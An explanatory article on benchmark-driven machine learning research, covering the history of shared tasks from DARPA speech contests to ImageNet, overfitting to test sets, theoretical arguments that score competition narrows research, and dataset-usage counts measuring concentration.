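# Benchmark chasing in machine learning and the narrowing of research

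## What benchmarks are and how they came to steer machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers compare methods mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a task, a dataset with separate parts for training and testing, and a metric. It lets two laboratories find out whose method makes fewer mistakes without first agreeing on a theory. The practice spread from speech recognition in the late 1980s to nearly all of machine learning, and then to other sciences. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for protein-structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods in a long-running benchmark contest. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) call this the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research.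 Critics hold that competition for scores has also narrowed research by reducing the variety of datasets, methods or questions the field works on.

### The parts of a benchmark

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows how the parts fit together. The task is to tell which digit, from 0 to 9, a small grey image contains. The data consist of 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high. The metric is the percentage of test images that a method gets wrong. Most benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by their score, and researchers call the best score so far the state of the art, or SOTA. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept a leaderboard on a personal website, and Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, reprint it as it stood in February 1999. Five of its 28 entries:

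| Method | How it decides | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Adds up weighted pixel values | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| K-nearest neighbours | Copies the label of the most similar training images | 5.0% | 500 |
| Support vector machine | Draws the boundary that keeps the classes furthest apart | 1.1% | 110 |
| LeNet-5, with distorted training images | Passes the image through layers of learned filters (a neural network) | 0.8% | 80 |
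| Boosted LeNet-4, with distorted training images | Combines several such networks | 0.7% | 70 |

The best methods now make about 13 mistakes, and researchers consider MNIST solved.

These numbers mean something only because the test images were new to the methods. A program that merely stored the 60,000 training images would label all of them correctly and might still fail on the next digit somebody wrote. On the test set, the score is an average over n images:

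test error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the method, xᵢ an image, yᵢ the digit it shows, and ℓ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Researchers want to know the expected error, which is the average over all the digits that the same population of writers might produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let researchers use the test error as an estimate of it: the test data played no part in building the method, each test item is an independent draw from one population, and there are enough items. The original government data did not meet the one-population condition, because census employees had written the training digits and high-school students the test digits. MNIST's creators therefore mixed the two sources before splitting them again.

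When the conditions hold, the typical gap between test error and expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For an error of 0.7% on 10,000 images, the usual formula gives a sampling error of about 0.08 percentage points. The last two rows of the table differ by ten images, so a different sample of test digits might have reversed their order. A good MNIST score supports conclusions only about other digits of the same kind. Conclusions about image recognition in general need further assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka's main complaint is that researchers seldom state them.

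### How scores replaced argument

AI had almost no benchmarks in its first three decades. Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs built a dataset of 1,800 handwritten characters in 1959, and Highleyman mailed it to other laboratories on punch cards, but probably fewer than twenty copies circulated. Elsewhere, researchers demonstrated their ideas on toy problems and argued about them. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history that draws on 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe rival schools that could not agree on what intelligence was, let alone how to measure it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid the leading schools millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Some of its programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked at meetings.

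Peer review did not help much. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that reviewers in computational linguistics gave high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to the rest. In information retrieval, the study of search, reviewers rewarded good numbers regardless of school. Even a funder without expertise could read a score on unseen data, and a rival could check it.

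Companies had sold expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules to facts specialists enter by hand, for problems as hard as medical diagnosis. The systems failed in cases their developers had not foreseen, and in the 1980s start-ups closed and grants became scarce. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a way to fund speech recognition that would immediately show the agency what its money had achieved. DARPA would choose the task, hand out shared data, hold back a test set and score every entrant with the same metric. The winner would get the grant, and all entrants would have to share their methods. This became known as the common task framework.

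Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model. This kind of statistical model learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow which, then picks the most likely sequence of words. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part.

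The government's own records make the 1987 result look weaker than this story suggests. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, describes a design that used about half of the recorded speech for training and the rest for tests, with separate scores for words and whole sentences. But Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, notes that BBN and CMU reported results on different sets of 100 sentences, about a month apart. BBN's system had trained on the voices of its four test speakers, while CMU's had the harder task of recognizing ten speakers whose voices it could not train on. Each laboratory could also use its own scoring software. In June 1988 all systems were tested on the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers and scored with standard software, though only some had trained on the test speakers' voices. The 1988 contest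 is therefore much better evidence that statistical systems had beaten rule-based ones.

Accounts differ on whether the contests helped cause the funding collapse or followed it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) treats the 1987 result as a cause of the collapse. Koch and Peterson, Hardt and Recht, and Church and Hestness all put the collapse first. Church, who worked in the field at the time, remembers that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America. That order seems more likely.

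The contests soon changed how researchers worked between them. Hardt and Recht quote Church's recollection that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year "began to evaluate themselves every hour". With a fixed test and quick scoring, a researcher could change one thing, check the score, and decide what to change next.

### From speech recognition to language models

Other fields quickly copied the arrangement. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing a collection of datasets online so that people could compare learning algorithms on the same tasks. Church and Hestness write that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. Koch and Peterson report that state-of-the-art results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for publication at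 the major machine learning venues, although they were never sufficient on their own.

The most famous case was the ImageNet challenge, an annual computer vision contest from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. The 2012 contest became the turning point for neural networks. Researchers often tested designs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, before paying for a full ImageNet run. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt credits ImageNet with supporting real improvements for nearly a decade under intense competition.

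Language models complicated benchmarking. A single model can now attempt almost any task a user can describe, so test suites such as SuperGLUE and HELM combine many tasks. MMLU contains 14,042 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and technology executives cite its scores to shareholders. Public rankings reduce the results to a single order. Hardt points out two weaknesses. First, developers train models on text from the open web, so outsiders cannot be sure how much material like the test a model was trained on. Second, when a ranking combines many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top, much as a minor candidate can change the outcome of an election. Developers and journalists still use such rankings to say which model is ahead, and new tests appear as fast as models solve the old ones.

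### Goodhart's law and overfitting

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise it. The speech contests were vulnerable to this from the beginning. Word accuracy counts "the" as much as the name of a ship, so a team could raise its score on small words without making its transcripts more useful. Church and Hestness report that the speech researcher Jack Godfrey saw a large gap between how systems performed in academic contests and on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Optimisation may not be the whole cause of that gap, since a contest can be a poor sample of real work before anybody competes in it.

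Overfitting to a test set is a more specific failure, in which repeated use of the same test data shapes the method so that its score rises on those data but not on new data. Hardt and Recht show how bad this could get with a deliberately silly procedure for a yes-or-no task. It generates k programs that guess at random, keeps those that happen to get more than half the test set right, and has them vote. The vote will do well on the test set but no better than a coin toss on new data. In general, if a researcher fixes k methods before looking at any score, the largest error in the estimated scores grows only as √(log k / n), where n is the number of test items. If each new method can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). For 1,000 methods and 10,000 test items, ignoring constants, these formulas give about 0.03 and 0.32.

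DARPA's testers knew the danger of teams re-using the test sentences to tune their systems. Pallett's 1987 rules forbade this, but allowed so many exceptions for comparing techniques that Pallett conceded the test material would have limited use afterwards.

Overfitting and narrowing are different problems, and either can occur without the other. In 1987, the test leaked into the methods because some of the speech systems' grammars had already been fitted to a list of sentences that included the test sentences. Yet the two laboratories in the contest disagreed about nearly everything, so their approaches had not narrowed. Conversely, if every group in a field refined the same kind of model on the same dataset and every gain held up on fresh data, the research would be narrow even though the scores were sound. The two problems also need different remedies, since a new test set from the same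 source exposes overfitting but doesn't widen what people work on.

### Three claims about narrowing, and a question about agents

Benchmark chasing means choosing research mainly by whether it will raise a score on an established benchmark. The criticism that it narrowed machine learning contains three claims, which each need different evidence.

One claim is that researchers concentrated on a few datasets, so that a handful of test sets came to represent whole problems. Counting which datasets researchers use can test this directly, but it cannot show whether anything of value was lost.

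Another complaint is that the field rewarded small gains. It dates back to at least 1995, when, as Aha recalled, Lorenza Saitta attacked the shared datasets at a machine learning conference for letting researchers publish dull papers on slight variations of existing algorithms. Many small gains can add up to a large one, so whether the complaint is fair depends partly on whether the gains were real.

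The most serious claim is that benchmarks discouraged unconventional research. Koch and Peterson argue that once a record score decides whether a contribution matters, the safest career choice is to make a small change to the current best method. They call the result a monoculture, a state in which one approach takes up nearly all of a field's effort. The early contests complicate this argument, because in 1987 theorists looked down on the hidden Markov model, and researchers took it seriously because of its score. Benchmarks can evidently help an outsider whose method already works, but it is less clear that they help one whose method needs five more years of work.

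AI systems now do some machine learning research. An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes changes to code or models, runs experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. In the basic loop, the agent edits a training program, runs it and reads a score, called the in-loop metric. If the score has risen, the agent keeps the edit; if not, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else. The speech researchers who tested their own systems every hour followed the same process, except that a person made the changes, and the same mathematics of repeated testing applies. A careful experimenter therefore also keeps a held-out evaluation, a test that neither the researcher nor the agent optimised against.

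The fourth question is whether such agents would amplify all three effects. They might, because they need a score to work at all, the established benchmarks supply one, and a rule that keeps only improvements favours small, safe edits. But they could just as well try more strange ideas. The caution that Koch and Peterson describe comes from people who have careers to protect and can run only a few experiments. An agent has no career, and a failed experiment uses up only computing time.

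## Theory: why competing on a score could narrow research, and when it would not

A field gains a great deal when somebody finds a much better method and loses little when other people's experiments fail, but a researcher whose experiment fails may lose a year's work and a publication. Much of the theoretical case that benchmarks narrow research starts from this mismatch. Another part is that even a researcher with no career worries could go wrong by following a score.

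### Safe projects and risky ones

In a hypothetical case that shows the mismatch, a researcher can spend the next few months on either a small change to the current best method or a new approach. The small change has a 60% chance of beating the record, and success would add 1 unit of progress to the field. The new approach has a 5% chance, but success would add 50 units.

| | Small change | New approach |
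|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the record | 60% | 5% |
| Worth to the field if it does | 1 | 50 |
| Average worth to the field | 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 |

On average, the new approach is worth about four times as much to the field. But the small change is twelve times as likely to produce a record, so an author who needs a record will choose the small change.

The pressure on researchers to choose small changes over the new approach depends on how many records their careers require. Suppose a doctoral student has time for five projects. If all five are small changes, the student has a 99% chance of setting at least one record, and replacing one of them with the new approach lowers that chance only to about 98%. But if the student needs three records, the same replacement lowers the chance from 68% to 49%.

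Publishing does work somewhat like this. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) observes that conference papers often present their results as beating the state of the art on some benchmark. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers also treat large models and elaborate training as signs of depth, so authors must add expensive experiments to a simple idea before anyone takes it seriously. In the example, this "complexity premium" would make the new approach more expensive without making it more likely to succeed. Diaz-Rodriguez argues this without counting how often reviewers behave this way.

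The conflict in the example arises because journals and employers reward every record about equally, not because results are measured. If a big success brought its author more than twelve times the reward of a small one, the author would take the risk too. Machine learning does reward big successes. According to Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), companies and laboratories hired thousands of people at very high salaries to work on similar methods after AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Such rewards are more likely to tempt a professor with a permanent post than a student in the last year of funding.

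The example also assumes that both projects take the same time. If the new approach takes more than about four times as long, the field does better when everybody makes small changes. So the field, like the author, benefits from some reluctance to back unconventional work.

### Tuned methods and shared tools

A new approach also has to compete with a method that many people have spent years improving. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that the established method already has tuned settings, training recipes, and hardware and tests that suit it. The new approach needs its own versions of much of this before anyone can compare the two fairly.

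Suppose, again with invented figures, that an old method scored 80% when it was new and that years of tuning raised it to 88%. A new method scores 84% when first tested, and similar tuning would raise it to 92%. Its inventor can report only the 84%, four points below the record, so reviewers who go by the score will reject the better method. Their doubt would still be reasonable, because nobody can know in advance that the new method would reach 92%, and a method that starts behind may be worse.

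An early lead can then grow by itself. Lotfi and colleagues draw on the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In a simple example, two approaches, A and B, are each worth 10 to the first researcher who tries them. Each user writes software and works out tricks that help the next user, which adds 1 to the worth of A or 2 to the worth of B. If the first researcher happens to pick A, it is worth 11 to the second researcher while B is still worth 10, so the second picks A too, and so does everyone after that. After ten users, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 30 after the same number of users, but no individual had a reason to switch. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an accident at the start can determine an outcome long afterwards.

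Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University and a leading defender of benchmark competition, describes the aftermath of 2012 in much the same way. He writes that other designs, which were easier to explain and far cheaper to run, could have produced the same jump in accuracy as AlexNet. If somebody had entered one of them, it might have attracted the investment and led to the later methods instead. He concludes that it mattered little which method won, because any method would have improved with that much money behind it.

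If the alternatives really needed less computation and were easier to explain, though, the field lost something by settling on AlexNet's descendants, even if accuracy rose just as fast as it otherwise would have. The size of the loss is unclear, since a design that could have matched AlexNet in 2012 might still have fallen behind over the next decade.

Lock-in should weaken as the small changes run out. When a method nears the highest score that a benchmark allows, the 60% chance in the first example falls and the new approach becomes more attractive. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary on benchmark culture, notes that researchers usually respond by designing a harder benchmark, which makes room for small gains again. Campolo argues that this also keeps attention on the current record instead of any final goal. A harder benchmark can end lock-in, though, if the old method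 does badly on it and a rival does well, as neural networks did on ImageNet.

### When a rising score leads to a dead end

A patient researcher with secure funding could still fail if the steps that raise the score lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare such a problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers as the wearer pulls them apart. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

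They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary program improved the networks by choosing some as parents and making altered copies of them. One version of the program favoured robots that finished close to the goal:

score = b − d

Here d is the distance between the robot's final position and the goal, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Another version, which Lehman and Stanley call novelty search, took no account of the goal. It favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished:

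novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k final positions nearest to it among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. The function dist gives the squared distance between two positions. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that chose parents at random.

| Maze | Favouring closeness to the goal | Favouring new positions | Random choice |
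|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | no result given |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. Robots in the dead ends scored well, so the score-following program kept breeding from them and did no better than random choice. Under novelty search, another robot in the same dead end received almost no credit, so the search continued elsewhere. Novelty search was also faster on the medium maze, where it needed about 18,000 trials on average and the score-following program needed 56,000.

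In a variant of the experiment that resembles a leaderboard, Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search again but described each robot only by its score, so the program rewarded unusual scores instead of unusual positions. It solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, and the program treated them as the same. A leaderboard likewise treats two methods with the same accuracy as equal, even if they work differently and only one of them could be improved much further. When the program recorded only which of 16 squares a robot had ended in, it still solved the maze, though it took about three times as long as with exact positions, so a lack of detail does not fully explain the failures.

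The result may not apply directly to research. Lehman and Stanley chose the hard maze because it was deceptive, and a given benchmark may not be. Researchers can also work out why a promising method scores badly and persist with it, which the program could not do.

Novelty search also has a weakness. In a maze with two outer walls missing, a robot could wander outside and finish somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then did barely better than following the score, and chance could explain the difference. Research is probably more like the open maze than the closed one, because there are endless ways to be original but useless. Even with novelty search, each robot had to be checked against the goal to determine when to stop. Similarly, a benchmark could be the best way to recognise a success even if it is a poor guide to where researchers should look.

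### Ideas that find a later use

Lotfi and colleagues build a broader argument on exaptation, biologists' term for a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. Bones that once worked the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear. Ideas and tools can also be put to new uses. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips for drawing images on a screen in real time, later made it practical to train large neural networks. U-Net, a network for marking out structures in biomedical images, became the core of programs that generate pictures. Testing how well GPUs and U-Net performed their original tasks could not have measured their value for these later uses.

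On this argument, an idea can find a second use only if somebody keeps it alive in the meantime. A field that judges work by its current scores gives little support to ideas that score badly now, and some of those ideas would have mattered later. The "exaptation tax" is the resulting loss or delay of discoveries. Lotfi and colleagues add that benchmark competition favours groups with plenty of computing power and pushes neighbouring disciplines to the margins, leaving fewer of the unusual combinations that lead to later discoveries.

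Their examples support part of this. GPUs and U-Net show that nobody can foresee every use of an idea. But neither needed protection before its later uses were found, because each already worked well for its original purpose. The examples better support working on many different problems, each perhaps with its own benchmark, than protecting work that does badly on all of them.

An obvious objection is that benchmarks succeeded. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt writes that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the progress is real but dispute how much credit benchmarks deserve for it. They reply that benchmarks could select neural networks only because a few researchers had kept working on them through two collapses in funding. They write that selection by benchmark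 "has harvested more than it has planted". They also argue that past success is no guide to alignment and safety, where people have not agreed on what success would be.

The reply refutes the claim that benchmarks alone produced the progress, but it does not show that they are using up the supply of ideas. Lotfi and colleagues themselves date the benchmark period from 1987, and neural networks survived 25 years of it before winning the ImageNet contest, though the pressure to compete on benchmarks may have delayed them. Benchmarks can also help ideas spread from one field to another. AlphaFold 2, one of the protein models behind the 2024 Nobel Prize, adapted designs from language research, and its contest scores made its success plain.

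The other objection is that nobody can observe a discovery that never happened, so no evidence could count against the tax. All the ideas that Lotfi and colleagues cite eventually succeeded. They concede that they cannot point to a particular loss, and they compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. When nobody knows which directions of research will matter, losing variety does harm on average, even if nobody can identify what was lost. They add that acting on their argument would waste some effort if it is wrong, while ignoring it may mean discarding what the field most needs if it is right.

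This is a good argument for funding some variety as insurance, but it doesn't show how much to fund. Money spent on a long shot is not available for a more promising project. The comparison with species is also weak, because extinction is permanent and a neglected idea can survive in a library. Lotfi and colleagues trace the mathematics of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, to a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, written in Finnish. More than a decade passed before researchers popularised the method for machine learning, so in that case neglect caused at most a delay.

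Researchers could partly test for the tax by taking a sample of abandoned methods, giving them as much tuning and computing power as the leading ones, and counting how many catch up. The test would miss ideas that nobody wrote down, but a low count would make a large tax less plausible.

### The case for competition

Donoho's main argument is that competition on shared tasks is a large part of why machine learning moved so fast. The competition works together with two other practices: researchers publish their data, and they publish code that others can run unchanged. Donoho calls the result frictionless reproducibility.

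Each practice depends on the others. If researchers share data and code but have no common challenge, they explore without a goal that outsiders share. A challenge without shared code, such as Netflix's $1 million contest, shows who won but does not let others build on the winning program. When the data are private, as in much clinical research, outsiders cannot repeat the work.

With all three in place, a researcher can download a rival's experiment, run it within minutes, change one thing and look at the score. If the score rises, they publish the new version and others start from there. Donoho contrasts this with earlier decades, when papers left out steps that turned out to matter. Attempts to repeat a result often stalled, and experienced scientists learned to distrust work from other laboratories. Donoho also points out that challenges had already raised face, fingerprint and voice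 recognition from poor performance to human level, using methods older than deep learning. On this view, the progress came from the way of working rather than from any one method.

Openness is a serious argument against the worry about narrowing, because it makes the field easier to enter. A student with an odd idea can test it against the best existing method without asking permission, and a good score can lead other researchers to take it seriously, as happened with hidden Markov models. But shared code also makes small changes easier, and probably by more, because it usually implements the current best method. Openness could therefore increase the number of unconventional attempts while reducing their share of all research.

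Donoho admits that modern challenges like DARPA's left no room for some kinds of answer that were once welcome. In earlier decades, a challenge to analyse a dataset might invite people to find an interesting view of it or to rethink what anyone could do with it. Donoho also warns that a set of random tweaks can win a close contest by luck, and relies on other researchers' scrutiny to distinguish such wins from real advances.

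Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, agrees with most of this. In *Metascience of Pull Requests* (2025), he calls frictionless reproducibility the primary driver of progress in machine learning and would press researchers only to be more open with code, data and models. But in an earlier comment on Donoho's article, quoted by Lotfi and colleagues, Recht likened the field to "a massively parallel genetic algorithm" in which researchers fixate on goals that allow hill climbing, meaning progress by small steps that each raise a score, and ignore other goals.

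Donoho and Recht can both be right, because a field could advance very quickly on every problem that has a usable score while neglecting the problems that have none. Donoho's evidence comes only from problems with scores, so we cannot tell from it what researchers gave up to work on them. The organisers of a discussion at a leading machine learning conference asked which research questions leaderboard climbing pushes aside or cannot answer (NeurIPS, *The Role of Benchmarks in the Scientific Progress of Machine Learning*).

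Having a score does not guarantee progress, either. In a discussion of Donoho's article that appears in Gelman (2024), *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a graph of certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer. The best models had barely improved on this measure in seven or eight years, although researchers had standard datasets for comparing them.

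### What changes when tries are cheap

An automated research agent changes the first example because a laboratory can run it many times. If each independent try at the new approach has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance is about 60% after eighteen tries, which matches the small change, and about 95% after sixty.

With sixty tries, the laboratory hardly has to choose between safety and risk. It could use five for small changes, with a 99% chance of a record, and the other 55 for the new approach, with a 94% chance of success. A student with time for only five projects can't divide them this way. This is the best theoretical reason to expect agents to widen research.

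The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Sixty agents running on the same language model have learned from the same texts, so they may propose much the same experiments. Suppose their sixty tries amount to five different experiments, each repeated twelve times. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The average number of successes is three with or without the duplicates, because each experiment that succeeds is counted twelve times.

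Cost matters as much as variety. If a fair test of the new approach requires training a large model from scratch, a laboratory may be able to afford only a few such tests. Its agents would then face odds like the student's, and a manager who wanted a record would direct them to small changes.

An agent can get stuck in dead ends even though it has no career to worry about. The evolutionary program that followed the score failed in 37 of 40 runs on the hard maze, and an agent that keeps an edit only when the in-loop metric rises follows a similar rule. Developers can also tell much more easily whether an agent has become better at raising scores than whether it has become more original. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that tests for such agents are most concentrated in machine learning engineering, where a computer can score the result. Novelty has no such clean test,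 so evaluators rely on AI judges, human ratings or comparisons with earlier papers.

Theory can describe these pressures but not determine their size, which depends on assumed numbers, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one set over the other. If the new approach has a 1% chance of success instead of 5%, its average worth falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 of the small change, and the field should prefer the small change too. The chance of at least one success would then be 45% with sixty independent tries and 5% with five.

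## Counts of dataset use: how concentrated the field became

Because papers name the data they use, anyone with enough of them can check whether researchers crowded onto a few datasets.

In an early complaint, *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 that reported experiments, 55 (37%) used data from the Irvine collection that Aha had started, and 34 (23%) used only Irvine or artificial data. Only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Wagstaff wrote that researchers had competed for years to classify the collection's irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

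These numbers are better evidence that researchers had lost touch with real problems than that they had concentrated on a few datasets. The Irvine collection contained many datasets, nearly two thirds of the papers with experiments did not use it, and data from a single year cannot show a trend.

### Measuring concentration

Nine years later, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) made the first count across the whole field. It used Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software recorded which papers used which datasets. The site started as a community project in 2018, and Facebook later took it over. Koch and colleagues downloaded its records in June 2021 and grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or machine translation. To avoid small samples and double counting, they kept only 133 of the larger, broader tasks. These covered 26,691 papers,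 which used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times.

For each task in each year, they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally a community's papers are spread over its datasets:

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × Σⱼ xⱼ)

Here n is the number of datasets and xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i. The numerator adds up the gaps in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. With few datasets, G cannot reach 1 even if all use falls on one of them, so Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1). They also left a task out of any year in which it had fewer than ten papers.

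Suppose a community has four datasets and uses them 40, 30, 20 and 10 times. The six gaps are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100, or 200 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 100 = 800 gives 0.25, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 0.33. Other invented cases show how the measure behaves:

| Uses of the four datasets | Sum of the six gaps | G | Corrected G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
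| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 48, 29, 15, 8 | 134 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 70, 20, 5, 5 | 210 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 300 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

### What the count found

By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, which is closer to the fourth row of the table than to the second. Comparing 2015 directly with 2020 could mislead, because communities had grown and new ones had appeared, and dataset use tends to be more unequal in larger communities. Koch and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. They controlled for each task's size and age and gave each task its own starting level. For a task of average size and age, the estimated rise in the Gini coefficient from 2015 to 2020 was 0.113.

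That is about the difference between the second and third rows of the table, where the most popular dataset goes from 40% of uses to 48%. So the change over five years was real but moderate, and the high level of concentration in 2020 is more striking.

Koch and colleagues still found a rise in concentration when they used a different measure of evenness and when they included smaller tasks. Concentration grew more slowly in language research than in other fields, and whether they found any growth there depended on the details of their statistical model.

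The records were incomplete. Koch and colleagues looked up 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences and found 59% of them on the site, though these had received 89% of the citations. Coverage rose from 39% of papers from 2015 to 69% of those from 2020, which might explain part of the trend. But the covered papers received at least 86% of citations in every year, which makes a large distortion less likely.

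A bigger difficulty is that the Gini coefficient can rise while a community uses more datasets, yet Koch and colleagues describe their result as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets". If a community uses four datasets 25 times each, its coefficient is 0. If researchers then create sixteen new datasets that are each used once, the coefficient rises to 0.70, the same as in the fourth row of the table, even though the original four datasets' share of all use has fallen from 100% to 86%.

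Something like this may explain part of the measured rise, because researchers were creating many new datasets that few others used. The count is good evidence that dataset use was very unequal and became more so, but weaker evidence of narrowing in the sense that variety fell.

### Borrowed datasets and the institutions behind them

Koch and colleagues also found that, in the typical task, most datasets had been made for that task, but most papers on the task used datasets made for other tasks.

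| Kind of task | Papers using borrowed datasets (median task) | Datasets made for the task (median task) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Image generation is an extreme case. Only 7.5% of its papers tested their programs on data designed for generating images, and the rest used data designed for other tasks, often recognising objects.

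Borrowing a dataset can be sensible. A team can create a new test with less effort by adding new labels to old photographs, and shared data have helped methods spread between fields. But a borrowed dataset may represent the new problem badly. The count cannot show how often this happened, because the website's records did not distinguish datasets that researchers had adapted from those they had used unchanged. There were also too few data to tell whether borrowing was increasing.

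Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that account for more than half of all recorded uses. When Koch and colleagues relaxed their rules for matching papers to datasets, the number fell to nine, including Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft and Google. They credited each dataset only to the institution of its paper's last author, even if other institutions helped create it. These figures describe where the popular datasets were created, not where they were used.

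Koch and colleagues worry that widely used datasets let a few rich institutions influence which questions researchers ask. Large datasets are expensive, and some need material that few organisations have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets, and these four accounted for about a third of all uses. One of them, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, was later withdrawn after a controversy over privacy. But Koch and colleagues say their data cannot establish whether funders' interests changed the direction of research.

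### Neglected benchmarks

A year later, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues used the same website to follow 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language (*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, 2022). Only about half had results from three or more dates. Use was again very unequal. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%.

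Age accounts for some of this, since older datasets have had more time to be used in papers. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results in 2018, the top 21% or 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined. Use of these datasets was still unequal, but much less so.

They then compared 20 popular datasets from that year with 20 neglected ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the neglected ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the neglected ones did. The popular datasets also served more kinds of task. Their popularity may have come from prestige, usefulness or both, and a comparison of 40 datasets can't separate the two.

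Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 series of record scores into three patterns of change over time. In 43% the record rose fairly steadily, in 35% it soon levelled off, and in 22% it stood still for a long time and then jumped. A record may be flat because methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest, not only because the task is finished.

Their check of the website was less reassuring than that of Koch and colleagues. From a sample of 365 papers, they estimated that the website held only about a third of the papers that had set new records. Both findings can be true, because a site can list a paper without listing all its results. The website's data are therefore more reliable for broad patterns of dataset use than for the history of any single record.

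### Language models and faster turnover

All these counts end before language models took over much of the field. In the slides *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren repeats the finding that most AI communities are moving towards fewer datasets, but adds that language-model benchmarks may be a recent exception "due to rapid saturation". A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish between them. Researchers then need a new benchmark, so no single dataset can dominate for as long as ImageNet did.

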